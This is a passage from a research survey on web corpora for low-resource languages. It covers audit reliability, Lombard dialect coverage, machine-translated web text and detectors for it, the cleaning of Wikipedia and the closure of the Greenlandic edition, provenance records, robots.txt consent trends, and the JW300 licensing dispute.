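Even when a sample of 100 lines contains no correct ones, the interval runs up to 3.7%, so the 5.6 million pairs of Arabic in Latin letters could include as many as 200,000 good ones. "No usable text" accurately describes only the nine corpora that volunteers read in full.

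Reading more lines narrows the interval only slowly. If 1,000 lines from HPLT 3.0 gave the same 12%, the interval would shrink to 10–14%, or roughly 163,000 to 228,000 entries. A sample of 1,000 lines is about as informative for a corpus of a million lines as for one of a billion.

### Whose judgement it is

The interval accounts only for random sampling, not for disagreement between raters. Two people checked Czech documents for Oepen and colleagues, and one marked 34% of the text as unnatural while the other marked 1%. The published interval for Czech is 24–30%, which contains neither rater's figure. "Unnatural" is an unusually vague category, but raters also disagree on ordinary translation labels. In *Quality Does Matter* (Ranathunga, de Silva and colleagues, 2024), three people labeled every pair in samples of Sinhala and Tamil parallel data. The average correlation between raters was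 0.40 for English–Sinhala and 0.57 for Sinhala–Tamil, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Most audits have one rater per line, so nobody can see such disagreements. WikiMatrix is a rare case where two audits can be compared, because both teams sampled its English–Lombard pairs. If boilerplate counts as acceptable in both audits, Kreutzer and colleagues' rater accepted 13% of pairs and Signoroni and Rychlý's accepted 31%. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since the intervals (8–21% and 23–41%) don't overlap. The audits used different raters and may have used different versions of the corpus, since one team lists 43,790 pairs and the other 10,435.

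The choice of what to count matters even more. In CCAligned's Kannada corpus, 46% of the sample was correct under the lenient rule, but only 9% was natural sentences and 31% was boilerplate. The Lombard part of CulturaX is 7% usable by Signoroni and Rychlý's count but would be 100% correct by the older count. An audit figure is hard to use unless the auditor also publishes the count for each label.

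Kreutzer and colleagues also argued that raters don't need to know the language. They had non-speakers repeat some of the speakers' work and compared the labels. On CCAligned, the two sets of labels matched for 79% of lines when the only choice was correct or not. With all six labels, the reported agreement was 66%, although the ten languages listed in the paper average nearer 54%. On OSCAR, agreement with six labels was 98%.

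Those percentages overstate non-speakers' accuracy when a corpus is nearly all good or nearly all bad. Agreement on Bambara in CCAligned was 96%, but only 6% of that corpus was correct, so a rater who rejected every line without reading it would have scored about 94%. On Turkish, where 45% of the pairs were correct and the rater had to judge real sentences, agreement fell to 64%. Non-speakers can probably spot a very bad corpus quickly, which is useful, but their figure for a half-good corpus is not very reliable.

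### Dialect and spelling

None of the six labels covers a line that is in the right language but the wrong dialect, and Kreutzer and colleagues recommended adding a label for this. For Lombard, the omission would have hidden one of the main findings. Lombard has a western and an eastern group of varieties, and writers use at least nine spelling systems. Signoroni and Rychlý therefore sorted the Lombard lines a second time, by spelling. They used an automatic classifier and checked some of its output by hand. They merged the nine systems into four groups because many lines were too short to place exactly.

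Eastern spellings made up 3% of the Lombard lines in HPLT 3.0, 13% in Glot500 and none in OLDI Seed, one of the cleanest sets. They made up 98% in CulturaX, but nearly all of that is the bot-written boilerplate. In FLORES+ they made up between 11% and 17%, a few hundred sentences meant for testing. The corpora therefore contain almost no usable Eastern Lombard text for training, and a model trained on them would mostly learn to write the Lombard of Milan or Ticino.

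The audit's only rater speaks Brescian, an eastern variety, and Signoroni and Rychlý acknowledge less confidence about some of the other spellings. A second rater from Milan might have accepted a few more western lines, which would, if anything, make the shortage of eastern text look worse.

### An AI agent that looks for defects

An audit describes one version of a corpus, so someone has to repeat it after the next crawl. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, tried to make the work reusable by using an AI agent, a language model that works through a task by calling software tools. They ran it on the Slovak part of FineWeb2. Slovak has 26.5 million documents, far more than Lombard, but it also has a large and very similar neighbour in Czech.

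The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. It could count and search all the documents but read at most 300 in a run, and its instructions did not specify a kind of defect to look for. For each problem it found, it had to write a rule that picks out the affected documents, such as a condition on the page's URL. A native speaker then labelled 255 documents without knowing whether each came from a rule, a comparison method or a random draw.

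Three runs cost between $2.21 and $2.84 each and together produced seven rules describing four kinds of problem. The largest is a content farm, a network of machine-generated pages, on free sites hosted by Google's Firebase. Its 1,408,437 pages make up 5.3% of the Slovak documents and 12.3% of the words. The farm was almost absent before 2022 and made up 38.7% of one crawl in 2023. Its pages got past FineWeb2's filters because the filters rated them as Slovak with high confidence and none was a near-copy of another.

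The speaker's labels supported six of the seven rules. Of the 19 farm pages labelled, 14 were defective, so the farm-page rule seems to catch some ordinary pages too. The unsupported rule targeted supposedly machine-translated sites, but only one of its 14 pages was defective, about the same rate as in random documents.

A simpler method did slightly better. The researchers gave the same model 300 preselected documents, without any tools, and asked it to propose rules. When they chose the documents with the lowest language identification scores, the speaker's labels supported four of the model's rules, compared with two or three in each agent run. That run cost $1.03. The model also found the content farm in a random sample of 300 documents, which would contain about 16 farm pages on average. A person reading 100 random documents would see about five, but might not notice that they belonged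 together because the farm is spread over 2,851 sites.

The agent's advantage was that it measured each rule against the full corpus and checked it on further documents. Anyone can now rerun all seven rules on the 26.5 million documents in under a second and apply them to a later crawl. But the labels only show whether the documents a rule catches are bad, not how many bad documents the rules miss, so the study doesn't replace estimating the share of usable documents from a random sample. Šuppa and colleagues ran the agent only on Slovak. The model might itself confuse Lombard with Piedmontese, so the method would still need a Lombard speaker.

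### Representation washing, and whether filtering answers it

Kreutzer and colleagues use the term "representation washing" for the false sense of progress that arises when datasets list many small languages but contain little good text in them. NLLB's 8.7 million Lombard pairs are a fair example. Researchers may turn to other work because a language looks covered, or a model trained on the bad text may perform poorly and lead people to conclude that the language is harder than it is. Kreutzer and colleagues ask dataset makers not to release corpora with almost no text in the stated language, and to publish quality notes for the rest.

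One reply is that developers filter a corpus before training on it, so a low usable share matters less than the amount of good text inside. Ranathunga and colleagues make a strong case for this. They ranked the sentence pairs in each parallel corpus by an automatic measure of how close the two sides are in meaning, then had people label 250 pairs each from the top 25,000, the bottom 25,000 and the whole corpus. For English–Sinhala in NLLB, 80% of the sampled pairs were correct in the top group, 41% in the bottom group and 44% in the whole corpus. A translation model trained on the top 25,000 did better than one trained on a human-curated set. Paid translators took nearly as long to correct those 25,000 pairs as to translate from scratch, and the corrections improved the model only a little.

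A random audit would have found 44% of the pairs in this corpus correct, without showing that the top-ranked pairs were better. But those pairs were mostly religious text in archaic language, so a model trained on them may struggle with everyday speech. The ranking also depends on a tool that can process Sinhala, and it started with a corpus in which nearly half the pairs were already correct.

Other evidence suggests that quality sometimes makes little difference even without better filtering. In *Does Corpus Quality Really Matter for Low-Resource Languages?*, Artetxe, Aldabe and colleagues (2022) built a Basque corpus from 33 chosen websites. Native speakers, who did not know which corpus each document came from, rated 66% of the new corpus as high quality, compared with under a third of mC4 and of CC100, another Common Crawl corpus. Models trained on the three corpora averaged almost the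 same score on five tasks, such as classifying topics and answering questions: 66.5 for the new corpus, 67.2 for mC4 and 67.9 for CC100. A model trained on Wikipedia, which is much smaller, scored 58.9.

The tasks did not include writing Basque, where bad training text would probably do more harm. The new corpus was also mostly news, while some tests used tweets, so the comparison does not separate the effect of quality from that of subject matter. All three large corpora had at least 400 million tokens, so even mC4's high-quality third was several times larger than any Lombard corpus.

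Kreutzer and colleagues compared their audit results for 21 languages with the scores of an existing translation model trained on this kind of data. The model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the share of correct sentences, 0.66 with corpus size, and 0.73 with the product of the two, which estimates the number of good sentences. If this pattern holds more widely, a large dirty corpus can train a better model than a small clean one, but it takes an accurate audit to tell when.

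They also tested filtering on the CCAligned corpora that were less than half correct. A strong language identification model raised the median share of correct pairs from 13.8% to 43.9%, but also removed 77.5% of the correct pairs. The Lingala corpus went from 8% correct to 80%, but shrank from 22,000 pairs to 3,000, which is probably too few to train a translation model. Filtering therefore seems to work for languages like Sinhala, where plenty of good text is mixed in with the bad, but to fail for many of the languages at issue in the charge of representation washing. Better tools since 2021 may have narrowed that gap, but the one used for HPLT 3.0 still labelled Romansh and Piedmontese as Lombard.

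## Finding machine-translated text, and the case of small Wikipedias

A fluent machine translation can pass every check described so far. It is in the right language, it isn't a copy of another page, and an auditor using the six labels would mark it correct. Corpus builders still want to find it, because a model that trains on it learns a translation program's mistakes along with the language. Free translation programs have been online since 1997, and few websites label the text they translate this way.

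### Counting the languages a sentence appears in

*A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) looks for machine translation by checking how many languages a sentence appears in, rather than judging each sentence separately. A publisher who pays translators usually buys only a few languages, while a program can translate a page into twenty for almost nothing, so a sentence that exists in many languages is more likely to have been translated by a program.

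Thompson and colleagues started from ccMatrix, a collection of 10.9 billion sentence pairs that other researchers had mined from 32 Common Crawl snapshots. The mining software, LASER, turns each sentence into a list of numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists whatever their language, so the software can pair the closest ones. Thompson and colleagues went through the pairs from best match to worst and joined them into groups.

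Suppose a sentence from a page of tips for boat owners exists in English, Spanish, Swahili and Portuguese. The software first finds an English–Spanish pair and starts a group with it. The next pair is English–Swahili. Its English sentence is already in the group, so the software adds the Swahili one. A Spanish–Portuguese pair then adds the Portuguese sentence in the same way, and the group spans four languages. If a Swahili–Portuguese pair turns up later, the software skips it because both sentences are already in the group.

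With duplicates removed, this gave 6.4 billion sentences in 2.2 billion groups, across 90 languages.

| Languages in the group | Share of groups | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.5% | 42.9% |
| 3–4 | 26.2% | 29.7% |
| 5–7 | 8.1% | 15.7% |
| 8 or more | 3.2% | 11.7% |

57.1% of the sentences were in groups of three or more languages. The average span was 4.0 languages for the ten languages with the most data and 8.6 for the ten with the least.

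The team used CometQE, a program trained on human ratings that scores a translation's quality without a correct version to compare it with. They scored a million pairs for each group size in each of eight directions, such as French to German. The average score fell from 74.5 for two-language groups to 68.3 for groups of eight or more, and it fell in all eight directions. People do carefully translate some texts, such as scripture and EU law, into many languages, but if those texts made up most of the large groups, the quality of these groups should not be the lowest.

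The subject matter also suggests machine translation. Linguists sorted 10,000 of the English sentences by topic, and the share classed as "conversation and opinion" rose from 22.5% in two-language groups to 40.1% in the largest groups. The team searched the web for 100 of these sentences. Most came from low-effort articles on subjects such as being taken more seriously at work, and the English showed no sign of being a translation. Thompson and colleagues infer that publishers write such pages in English for advertising money and then translate them in bulk. The most direct evidence came in private messages to the team from ParaCrawl's developers, who said that simple rules for spotting translation plug-ins remove most of the text pairs they scrape in low-resource languages that popular translation programs support.

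The evidence is weaker for small languages than for large ones. The quality test covered eight translation directions, all between English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese, so it did not measure the drop in quality for any low-resource language. The grouping method might also produce some of the drop. A sentence joins a group by matching one member, so a group of eight has had more chances to take in a bad match than a group of two. LASER also scores machine translations about three points higher than human ones, so ccMatrix probably contains a larger share of them than the web does.

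Thompson and colleagues also conclude that machine translation makes up a large part of all web text in the smaller languages, including text with no known translation. Calculating that share requires the total number of sentences crawled in each language, which they had for only the 54 largest of the 90 languages. For the 36 smallest, they inferred the claim from the larger ones. They don't expect it to hold for languages that translation programs don't support.

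The crawls run from December 2017 to February 2020, ending more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, so the share today is probably higher. The Slovak content farm described earlier, for example, barely existed before 2022.

### What detectors can do now

A corpus builder who wants to remove machine translations usually doesn't have the original texts. In *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) tested detectors without the originals in English, Spanish, Afrikaans and Swahili. They asked three chatbots, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, whether a person or a program had translated each text. They also fine-tuned two smaller models, mDeBERTa and XLM-R, on examples of known origin.

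For English and Spanish, the human examples were professional translations of EU legislation. For Afrikaans and Swahili, they were sentences from FLORES+, with only 3,000 training examples per language. The machine examples came from four open models translating the same source texts, so the detectors could not use subject matter to tell the two kinds apart.

The scores below are balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of human text that a detector recognises as human and the share of machine text that it recognises as machine. Random guessing scores 50%. A passage is a run of sentences, typically two to five, with a total length of up to 300 tokens.

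| Language | Type of text | mDeBERTa, sentences | mDeBERTa, passages | XLM-R, sentences | XLM-R, passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | EU law | 66% | 80% | 71% | 66% |
| English | Medical | 52% | 74% | 51% | 86% |
| English | Conversational | 58% | 76% | 54% | 80% |
| Spanish | EU law | 65% | 69% | 64% | 77% |
| Spanish | Medical | 67% | 78% | 66% | 80% |
| Afrikaans | FLORES+ | 67% | 97% | 64% | 87% |
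| Afrikaans | Conversational | 67% | 94% | 75% | 80% |
| Swahili | FLORES+ | 66% | 73% | 64% | 75% |
| Swahili | Conversational | 59% | 62% | 55% | 84% |

On single sentences no score exceeds 75%, and on English medical text both models are close to guessing. Scores were higher on passages in 17 of the 18 comparisons, probably because many signs of machine translation appear only in how sentences follow one another. This makes machine translation harder to detect in parallel corpora, which mostly store sentences individually.

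Suppose a Swahili corpus has a million passages, half of them machine translations, and a detector correctly classifies 75% of each half. Deleting everything it flags removes 375,000 machine translations, along with 125,000 passages that people wrote. Of the 500,000 passages left, a quarter are still machine translations.

The chatbots were worse. They labelled most text as human, so they rarely caught machine translations. On the Swahili sentences from FLORES+, GPT-5 flagged 14% of the machine translations and 25% of the human ones, which is worse than random guessing. Showing the chatbots six labelled examples did not reliably help.

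A fine-tuned detector partly learns the traits of the programs whose translations it was trained on. For English and Spanish, Yemanberhan and colleagues also tested the detectors on translations by the three commercial chatbots, which had supplied no training examples. The detectors caught a smaller share of these in all 20 comparisons, by 6 to 12 percentage points. Translation quality may explain some of the drop, because the commercial models probably translate better than the four open ones, and some detectors are worse at catching good translations. When reading passages, mDeBERTa caught 88% of the machine translations in the lowest quality band and 55% of those in the highest.

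They had no such test for Afrikaans or Swahili, so the 97% for Afrikaans is a best case. Machine-translated text on the web comes from more than 25 years of translation programs, and hardly any of it comes from the four models whose output the detector was trained on.

Some text is machine-translated and then edited by a person. Polar Journal's *Greenlandic AI translator inspires small languages around the world* (2024) describes an AI translator at Sermitsiaq, a newspaper that usually writes its articles in Danish and publishes them in Greenlandic a few hours later. The newspaper's own translators edit the output. A detector might well flag such an article as machine-translated, even though a professional has checked it.

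### False accusations in Kazakh

People also use detectors to judge students. These tools look for AI-written text in general, including machine translation. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (Ozaman, 2026) tested five free detectors, all trained on English, on 1,530 Kazakh passages that were online before ChatGPT came out. One detector wrongly flagged 81.4% of the passages as AI-written, and another flagged 79.6% of the student reports and essays.

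A third detector, Fakespot, flagged 25.5% of the human passages and about 35% of the machine-written ones. If 5% of submissions were machine-written, 93% of the passages it flagged would be human-written. When Ozaman raised the tools' thresholds so that they flagged only 1% of human writers in a separate Kazakh sample, none caught more than 1.3% of the machine text.

Training a detector on Kazakh helps a great deal. Ozaman's detector flagged 0.9% of human passages and caught 85.2% of the text from AI models whose output it had trained on, but only 61.3% of the text from two models built for Kazakh whose output it had not seen. Ozaman chose the detector's settings while looking at the test results, so those scores are probably a little high.

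High accuracy scores for single-language detectors can be misleading. Ammar, Hadi and Butt (2025), in *AI-Generated Text Detection in Low-Resource Languages*, report 91.26% accuracy for Urdu. The AI-generated text in their tests came only from the three models that had supplied the training examples, and they don't say how often the detector mislabelled human writing as AI-generated. They also cut long texts into overlapping pieces before dividing the pieces between training and testing, so parts of the same text could be in both.

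Ozaman's study also offers a little evidence about web corpora. After building the collection, Ozaman, a native speaker, read 52 of the supposedly human-written passages, which came from encyclopedia, news, general web and educational pages. Five of them, about 10%, read like machine translation. The sample is small, so the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 21%, but most languages don't have even a rough estimate based on a speaker reading the text.

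### Wikipedia without the junk

Developers often treat Wikipedia as clean text and judge the rest of the web against it. In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) cleaned every non-English edition with steps that developers normally apply to web pages. They removed characters from scripts the language does not use, then duplicate articles, then near-duplicates.

These steps removed 29.36% of all articles and 11.68% of all characters. Almost all the removed articles were near-copies, and bots had written most of those by filling in a template for each town or species. Cebuano lost 80% of its 6.1 million articles. Cebuano, Swedish, Dutch and Vietnamese together lost about 7.6 million, so the overall share of articles removed depends heavily on a few very large editions.

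Small editions varied a lot. The Yoruba edition lost almost 60% of its 33,819 articles when exact copies were removed, and many of those copies contained only the word for "Reference". In the Dagbani edition, 48 articles about different places had the same one-sentence text. But when Tatariya and colleagues sorted the editions into four tiers by how much of each survived filtering, 113 editions in the least-resourced languages were in the top tier. They take that as a sign of dedicated volunteers.

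The top tier is a weak guarantee of quality, though. The steps catch repetition and foreign scripts, but Tatariya and colleagues note that they miss English pasted into an edition that uses the Latin alphabet. The steps also can't catch a unique article written in bad Greenlandic. An edition full of mistranslations could therefore lose almost nothing and be placed in the top tier.

The Scots edition shows that human authorship doesn't guarantee good text either. In August 2020, readers found that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had written about 23,000 of its articles, at least a third of the total, mostly as English with altered spellings. Even a perfect machine-translation detector would not have flagged any of them. Editors reviewed the site and deleted most of these articles, and the edition shrank from about 55,000 articles in 2018 to about 40,000 in 2021. It had about 34,000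 in November 2026.

### Greenlandic, Inuktitut and four African editions

Machine translation is the main complaint in MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025). Kenneth Wehr, a German who had moved to Copenhagen to study Greenlandic, took over the Greenlandic Wikipedia around 2021 and began by deleting almost everything in it. Volunteers on four African editions estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine audited the edition in Inuktitut, a Canadian language close to Greenlandic, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the longer pages contained machine-translated parts. Both figures are estimates, the African one based on volunteers' impressions, so neither is as reliable as a count by several speakers would be.

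On 12 September 2025, the Language Committee of Wikimedia, the movement that runs Wikipedia, accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic edition. Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025) gives the reasons. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlanders had contributed in two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Experimental Greenlandic translators, and later tools such as Google Translate, had often produced nonsense, which the only active administrator had to find and delete. The committee cited the risk of harm to the language and a seemingly negative attitude to the project in Greenland.

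It decided to move the remaining content to the Incubator, Wikimedia's site for test editions. The move seems to have gone ahead, since KidzSearch's encyclopedia entry *Greenlandic language* links to a Greenlandic test edition there.

Closing an edition doesn't remove the copies other people already hold, and it may not stop new ones from being made. In November 2025, a request was posted on Wikimedia's (2025) public work tracker for the team that supplies its bulk data to stop producing dumps of closed projects. Staff started on it in the new year and later marked it as blocked or paused.

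### Testing the feedback loop

MIT Technology Review describes a "doom spiral" in which someone publishes bad machine translations, developers scrape them, a new model learns from them, and people use that model to publish more. Each of these causal steps needs its own evidence.

The Greenlandic committee's record, the Inuktitut audit and Ozaman's reading are good evidence that bad or machine-translated text has been published in real collections. For the small-language web as a whole, the claim still rests on an inference by Thompson and colleagues.

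Researchers have also roughly measured scraping, and found large amounts of Wikipedia text in both FineWeb2 and the Lombard part of CulturaX. Nobody has counted how many of the mistranslated articles in an edition like the Inuktitut Wikipedia get through a developer's filters.

There is less evidence that models learn the mistakes. Tatariya and colleagues trained small models in 50 languages, first on the raw Wikipedia and then separately on the cleaned one, and tested them on sorting texts by topic. Most scores differed by less than 5 points, although the Cebuano model gained 12 points from cleaning. The Acehnese model lost 12 points, perhaps because cleaning left too little text from an edition of only 13,000 articles. When the team instead started from XLM-R, a model already trained on other languages, cleaning raised the Acehnese score by 8 points. Removing the same number of articles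 at random did more harm on average than removing those the filters picked.

Models seem to learn less from bad Wikipedia text than from good text. But the filters mostly removed copies and templates, and no test had a model write text, so these results don't show whether a model trained on mistranslated articles repeats their mistakes. The best-documented case of an error passing from Wikipedia into a language tool is still the English that Penedo and colleagues found in FineWeb2's list of common Dagbani words.

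How far the errors would build up depends on two numbers that nobody has measured. Let d be the share of sentences that a translation tool gets wrong when it trains on clean text. Let s be the share of its training text that is uncorrected output from the previous tool, and k the rate at which it repeats the errors it finds there. The next tool's error rate is then

next error rate = d + s·k·(current error rate)

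With d at 10%, s at 0.6 (the top of the African volunteers' range) and k at 0.5, the error rate rises from 10% to 13%, then 13.9%, and levels off at about 14.3%. Errors grow without limit only if s times k reaches 1, which at this value of s means k of about 1.7. k could be that high because a model tends to produce whichever form it has seen most often, so a mistake found in 60% of the examples might turn up in nearly all of the output. The calculation doesn't account for s rising if speakers stop writing, or for developers filtering their data, tools improving for other reasons, and active volunteers correcting errors in their edition.

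The claim that models trained on the bad articles produce new ones is entirely inferred. In its record, the committee blames particular tools for the nonsense in Greenlandic, but nothing there shows that those tools were trained on the Greenlandic Wikipedia. Google Translate could have made its mistakes because it had too little Greenlandic training data of any kind.

Testing this directly would take fairly little work. A Greenlandic speaker could list made-up words and impossible endings from the articles that Wehr deleted, then search dated web crawls for pages that copied them. They could also check whether translation models trained before and after those dates produce the same forms. If the forms appear only in the later models, and then on new pages, the loop exists for Greenlandic.

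## Recording where each text came from and what its terms allow

Tracing a mistake in Greenlandic text through old crawls requires the address and date of each page. Common Crawl keeps both, but many corpora built from it drop one or the other. The address and date are not enough to work out who wrote a text, what they allowed, or what others have done with it since.

### Fields of a provenance record

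Bender and Friedman's *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (2018) asks dataset makers to describe the speakers, the annotators, the language variety, and the situation in which people spoke or wrote. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru and colleagues, 2021) lists questions for dataset makers to answer, from why they made the dataset to who maintains it, including whether the people in the data consented and whether they can withdraw that consent. Both kinds of document describe a dataset as a whole, which suits a few hundred hours of recordings better than a crawl of ten million pages.

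IEEE (2025), an engineering association that publishes technical standards, approved a recommended practice on the provenance of Indigenous peoples' data on 10 September 2025 and published it on 14 November. It sets common parameters for describing such data and embedding the description digitally. It aims to keep data connected to people and place, so that Indigenous peoples can take part in decisions about later uses and, where appropriate, share in the benefits. According to the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's page *IEEE Provenance*, it covers historical collections, which would include old tapes, as well as new data. Baker (2025), in *U of A expert leads process to codify the first global standard*, explains provenance as "origin and history of use", so someone has to update the record whenever the data goes to a new user. The practice is a recommendation, so it binds only those whose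 funder, archive or contract requires it.

Together these guides suggest roughly nine fields. The last column fills them in for Amina's invented post about the late rains.

| Field | What to write down | Amina's post |
|---|---|---|
| Producer | Who wrote, spoke or translated it, or which program did | Amina |
| Place | Where the producer lives or spoke, and the web address | Near Kano; the page's address |
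| Date | When the producer made it and when someone collected it | July; the time of the crawler's visit |
| Language variety | Language, dialect and script, and who or what chose the label | Hausa, Latin script, labelled by software |
| Collection method | Crawl, scan, recording or commission, with the software used | Common Crawl, then text extraction |
| Licence | Terms on the text itself, separate from those on the corpus | None on the post |
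| Site terms | Dated copies of robots.txt and the terms of service | Crawlers allowed |
| Consent | Who agreed, to what, and how they can withdraw | She asks people to write first; nobody has |
| Later changes | Edits, filtering, removal requests, new versions | Her name and notice lost in extraction |

The language field should include the source of the label because labels can be wrong. JW300, a large corpus of religious translations, has 48 codes for sign languages. Kreutzer and colleagues found that the text under all 48 is in unrelated large languages, usually the most spoken language of the country where people use the sign language. Twelve other codes look like codes for varieties of Javanese but stand for dialects that have no standard code.

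The web addresses recorded as a text's source can stop working. *Open but Incompatible* (van Gassen, 2026) audited more than twenty families of corpora used for African languages and found that 402 of the 405 source addresses for the Congolese Radio Corpus are dead. Anyone who wants to check that corpus against its sources now needs saved copies of them.

Licence labels are unreliable too. Van Gassen found that Tanzil, a Quran collection, was labelled CC-BY, which normally requires only credit, but its terms prohibited derivative works. The licence claimed for WAXAL, a collection of African speech, conflicts with its dataset page. Even an accurate label may cover very little. The licence that HPLT (2023) attached to its web corpora waives all rights in the packaging, and the consortium states that it owns none of the text.

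A public list of who wrote what could expose people to harassment or worse. Collectors can publish a code for each contributor and keep the names in a separate file, as long as someone looks after the file.

### What a web page tells a crawler

Before fetching pages, a well-behaved crawler requests the file robots.txt from the top level of a site. The file groups its rules by crawler. Suppose the company that hosts Amina's blog publishes this:

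```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

GPTBot is OpenAI's crawler for training data, and the single slash bars it from the whole site. The asterisk covers every crawler that the file doesn't name, so Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, is allowed to take everything except drafts. OpenAI could then get Amina's post from Common Crawl's archive without visiting the site. The host could block CCBot too, but that would also keep the post from the university labs that build Hausa corpora from the archive.

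The robots.txt format dates from the mid-1990s and became an internet standard in 2022. Because it can only allow or refuse crawling, a site can't use it to allow a Hausa dictionary project and refuse a commercial chatbot if both get their text from the same crawler. The file also isn't copied along with the page, so a rule change in 2026 doesn't affect a corpus from 2023 unless the corpus builder checks the file again.

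Terms of service can set detailed conditions in ordinary language, and a court may enforce them, but most crawlers ignore them. Most crawlers also ignore licence notices, such as a Creative Commons badge at the foot of a page. A badge may apply only to the site owner's own writing and leave the rights in readers' comments unclear.

### Consent in Crisis

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) measured how restrictions changed up to April 2024 on the websites behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three English corpora drawn from Common Crawl. The study came from the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer research group.

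The researchers took the 2,000 sites that supplied the most text to each corpus, about 3,950 sites after removing duplicates. They added 10,000 sites drawn at random from the 10.1 million that appear in all three corpora. The Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, supplied monthly copies of each site's robots.txt and terms of service from January 2016 onwards. Paid annotators labelled all the large sites and 2,000 of the random ones by purpose and content, and software sorted the terms by how strict they were.

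| Text from sites whose robots.txt fully blocks at least one of the crawlers studied | 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All three corpora | about 1% | 5–7% |
| The largest sites | under 3% | 20–33% |
| News sites among the largest | 3% | nearly 45% |

Most of the change came just after OpenAI and Google introduced separate crawler names for AI training in mid-2023. Terms of service restricted far more text, but the estimates are rough: about 45% of C4, and 52.8% of RefinedWeb, plus or minus 30 points.

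The table counts a site as restricted if it blocks any of the crawlers, and most such sites block OpenAI's. C4's largest sites blocked OpenAI's crawlers from 25.9% of their text, Common Crawl's from 13.3%, and Meta's from 4.1%. A developer who relied on Common Crawl would have lost about half as much text as one who relied on OpenAI's crawlers.

On 4.5% of sites, the owners also made a mistake in robots.txt, blocking crawler names that Anthropic says are not its own but leaving out ClaudeBot, the crawler it does run. Longpre and colleagues report that 35.1% of sites had terms against crawling but no robots.txt. This seems to conflict with their finding that almost every large site now has the file, though the count may include sites whose file restricts nothing.

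Longpre and colleagues forecast that robots.txt would close off another 2–4% of the three corpora by April 2025. They extrapolated from past trends, mainly a single jump then less than a year old, so the forecast is weak evidence about what has happened since. They take no position on whether a site with no restrictions has consented to anything.

All three corpora are in English, so the study didn't measure sites in low-resource languages. The random sample is a rough guide to them, because it consists mostly of blogs and small organisations' sites, as the web pages in many small languages probably do. In that sample, 3.4% of sites had a restrictive robots.txt and 15.7% had restrictive terms, compared with 26.5% and 51.2% of the largest sites.

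Languages that depend on a few large broadcasters for text could fare much worse. The BBC, one of the main publishers of Hausa news, announced in October 2023 that it was blocking the crawlers of OpenAI and Common Crawl. If the block covers its Hausa pages, a policy written mainly with English journalism in mind keeps a large source of new Hausa text out of Common Crawl's archive.

### Licences and languages in published datasets

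The Data Provenance Initiative has also audited datasets that developers download ready-made. Its first audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), covered more than 1,800 text datasets and found that over 70% of the licences were missing on popular hosting sites, with error rates above 50%. Developers who filter by the licences shown on these sites would therefore exclude many datasets they could use and keep some they couldn't.

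The group's later audit of nearly 4,000 datasets found that they covered 608 languages, a number that had grown over the years. But the balance of data between languages hadn't improved significantly since 2013. A dataset that adds ten languages with a few thousand sentences each increases the number of languages covered but barely changes how evenly the data is spread among them.

### JW300

Jehovah's Witnesses publish their magazines, *Awake!* and *The Watchtower*, in hundreds of languages on their website, jw.org. *Questions From Readers* (The Watchtower, April 2018) reminded members that the site's terms forbid posting its articles on another website or a file-sharing site. People may email a copy or share a link.

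*JW300* (Agić and Vulić, 2019) is a complete crawl of the publications on jw.org, the Jehovah's Witnesses' website, with 1,335,376 articles and about 109 million sentences in 343 languages. Most articles are translations from English and have the same number in every language, so software could match their sentences. The average language pair had about 92,000 matched sentences. For many African languages, the Bible was the only comparable source.

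Agić and Vulić described the corpus as free for all non-commercial use. They called the site's terms "very closely aligned" with CC BY-NC-SA, a Creative Commons licence that lets people share a work non-commercially if they give credit and keep the same licence. Their conference poster gives the licence as "CC-BY-NC-SA-ish". But the site's terms, as *The Watchtower* had quoted them, did not let people repost the material, which CC BY-NC-SA allows.

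Other researchers copied the claim along with the data. *Contextual Text Embeddings for Twi* (2021), a paper on models for a Ghanaian language, repeats almost word for word that JW300 is free for non-commercial use. Members of Masakhane, the network of African language researchers, wrote scripts to download the corpus and used it to train early translation models for pairs such as English–Zulu and English–Yoruba. According to *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025), JW300 covers more than 100 African languages.

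According to *Masakhane*, an undated case study, a legal centre in Nairobi audited Masakhane's use of the corpus in 2023 and found it unauthorised. Masakhane then asked the Jehovah's Witnesses for permission, and they refused. *Modeling the Sacred* (Hutchinson, 2024) reports the same legal advice and refusal.

It is less clear who took the corpus offline, and when. Van Gassen writes that OPUS, a public library of parallel texts, removed JW300 after a 2023 legal audit confirmed the breach. But JW300 was already unavailable in 2022, because its distributors had no permission from the copyright holder. Unless it came back online, the audit can't have caused the removal. Okorie and Marivate (2024), in *How African NLP Experts Are Navigating the Challenges of Copyright*, attribute the removal to a decision by the copyright holder. That would fit the earlier date, though they don't give a date.

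Accounts also differ on what the terms prohibit. The *Masakhane* case study reports an explicit ban on text and data mining, while Adjovi and colleagues, in their Hausa and Fongbe survey, report a ban on machine learning. Watchtower's *Terms of Use* for its app mention neither among the prohibited uses, but they forbid reposting and the distribution of tools made to scrape text. The website's terms may differ from the app's, and both may have changed since 2019. A dated copy of the terms, distributed with JW300, would have shown what they allowed on the day of the crawl.

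Whether the copying was illegal depends on the country. *Masakhane* points out that EU law now lets research organisations mine text regardless of a website's terms, and that American courts might treat such research as fair use. Most African countries have no clear exception of either kind. A team in Nairobi can therefore face more legal risk than one in Paris for training the same model on the same Yoruba sentences.

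Masakhane stopped using JW300, halted translation projects that depended on it, and could not deploy or share the models trained on it. Masakhane turned towards data that communities produce themselves. Okorie and Marivate describe the effect on African language technology as major.
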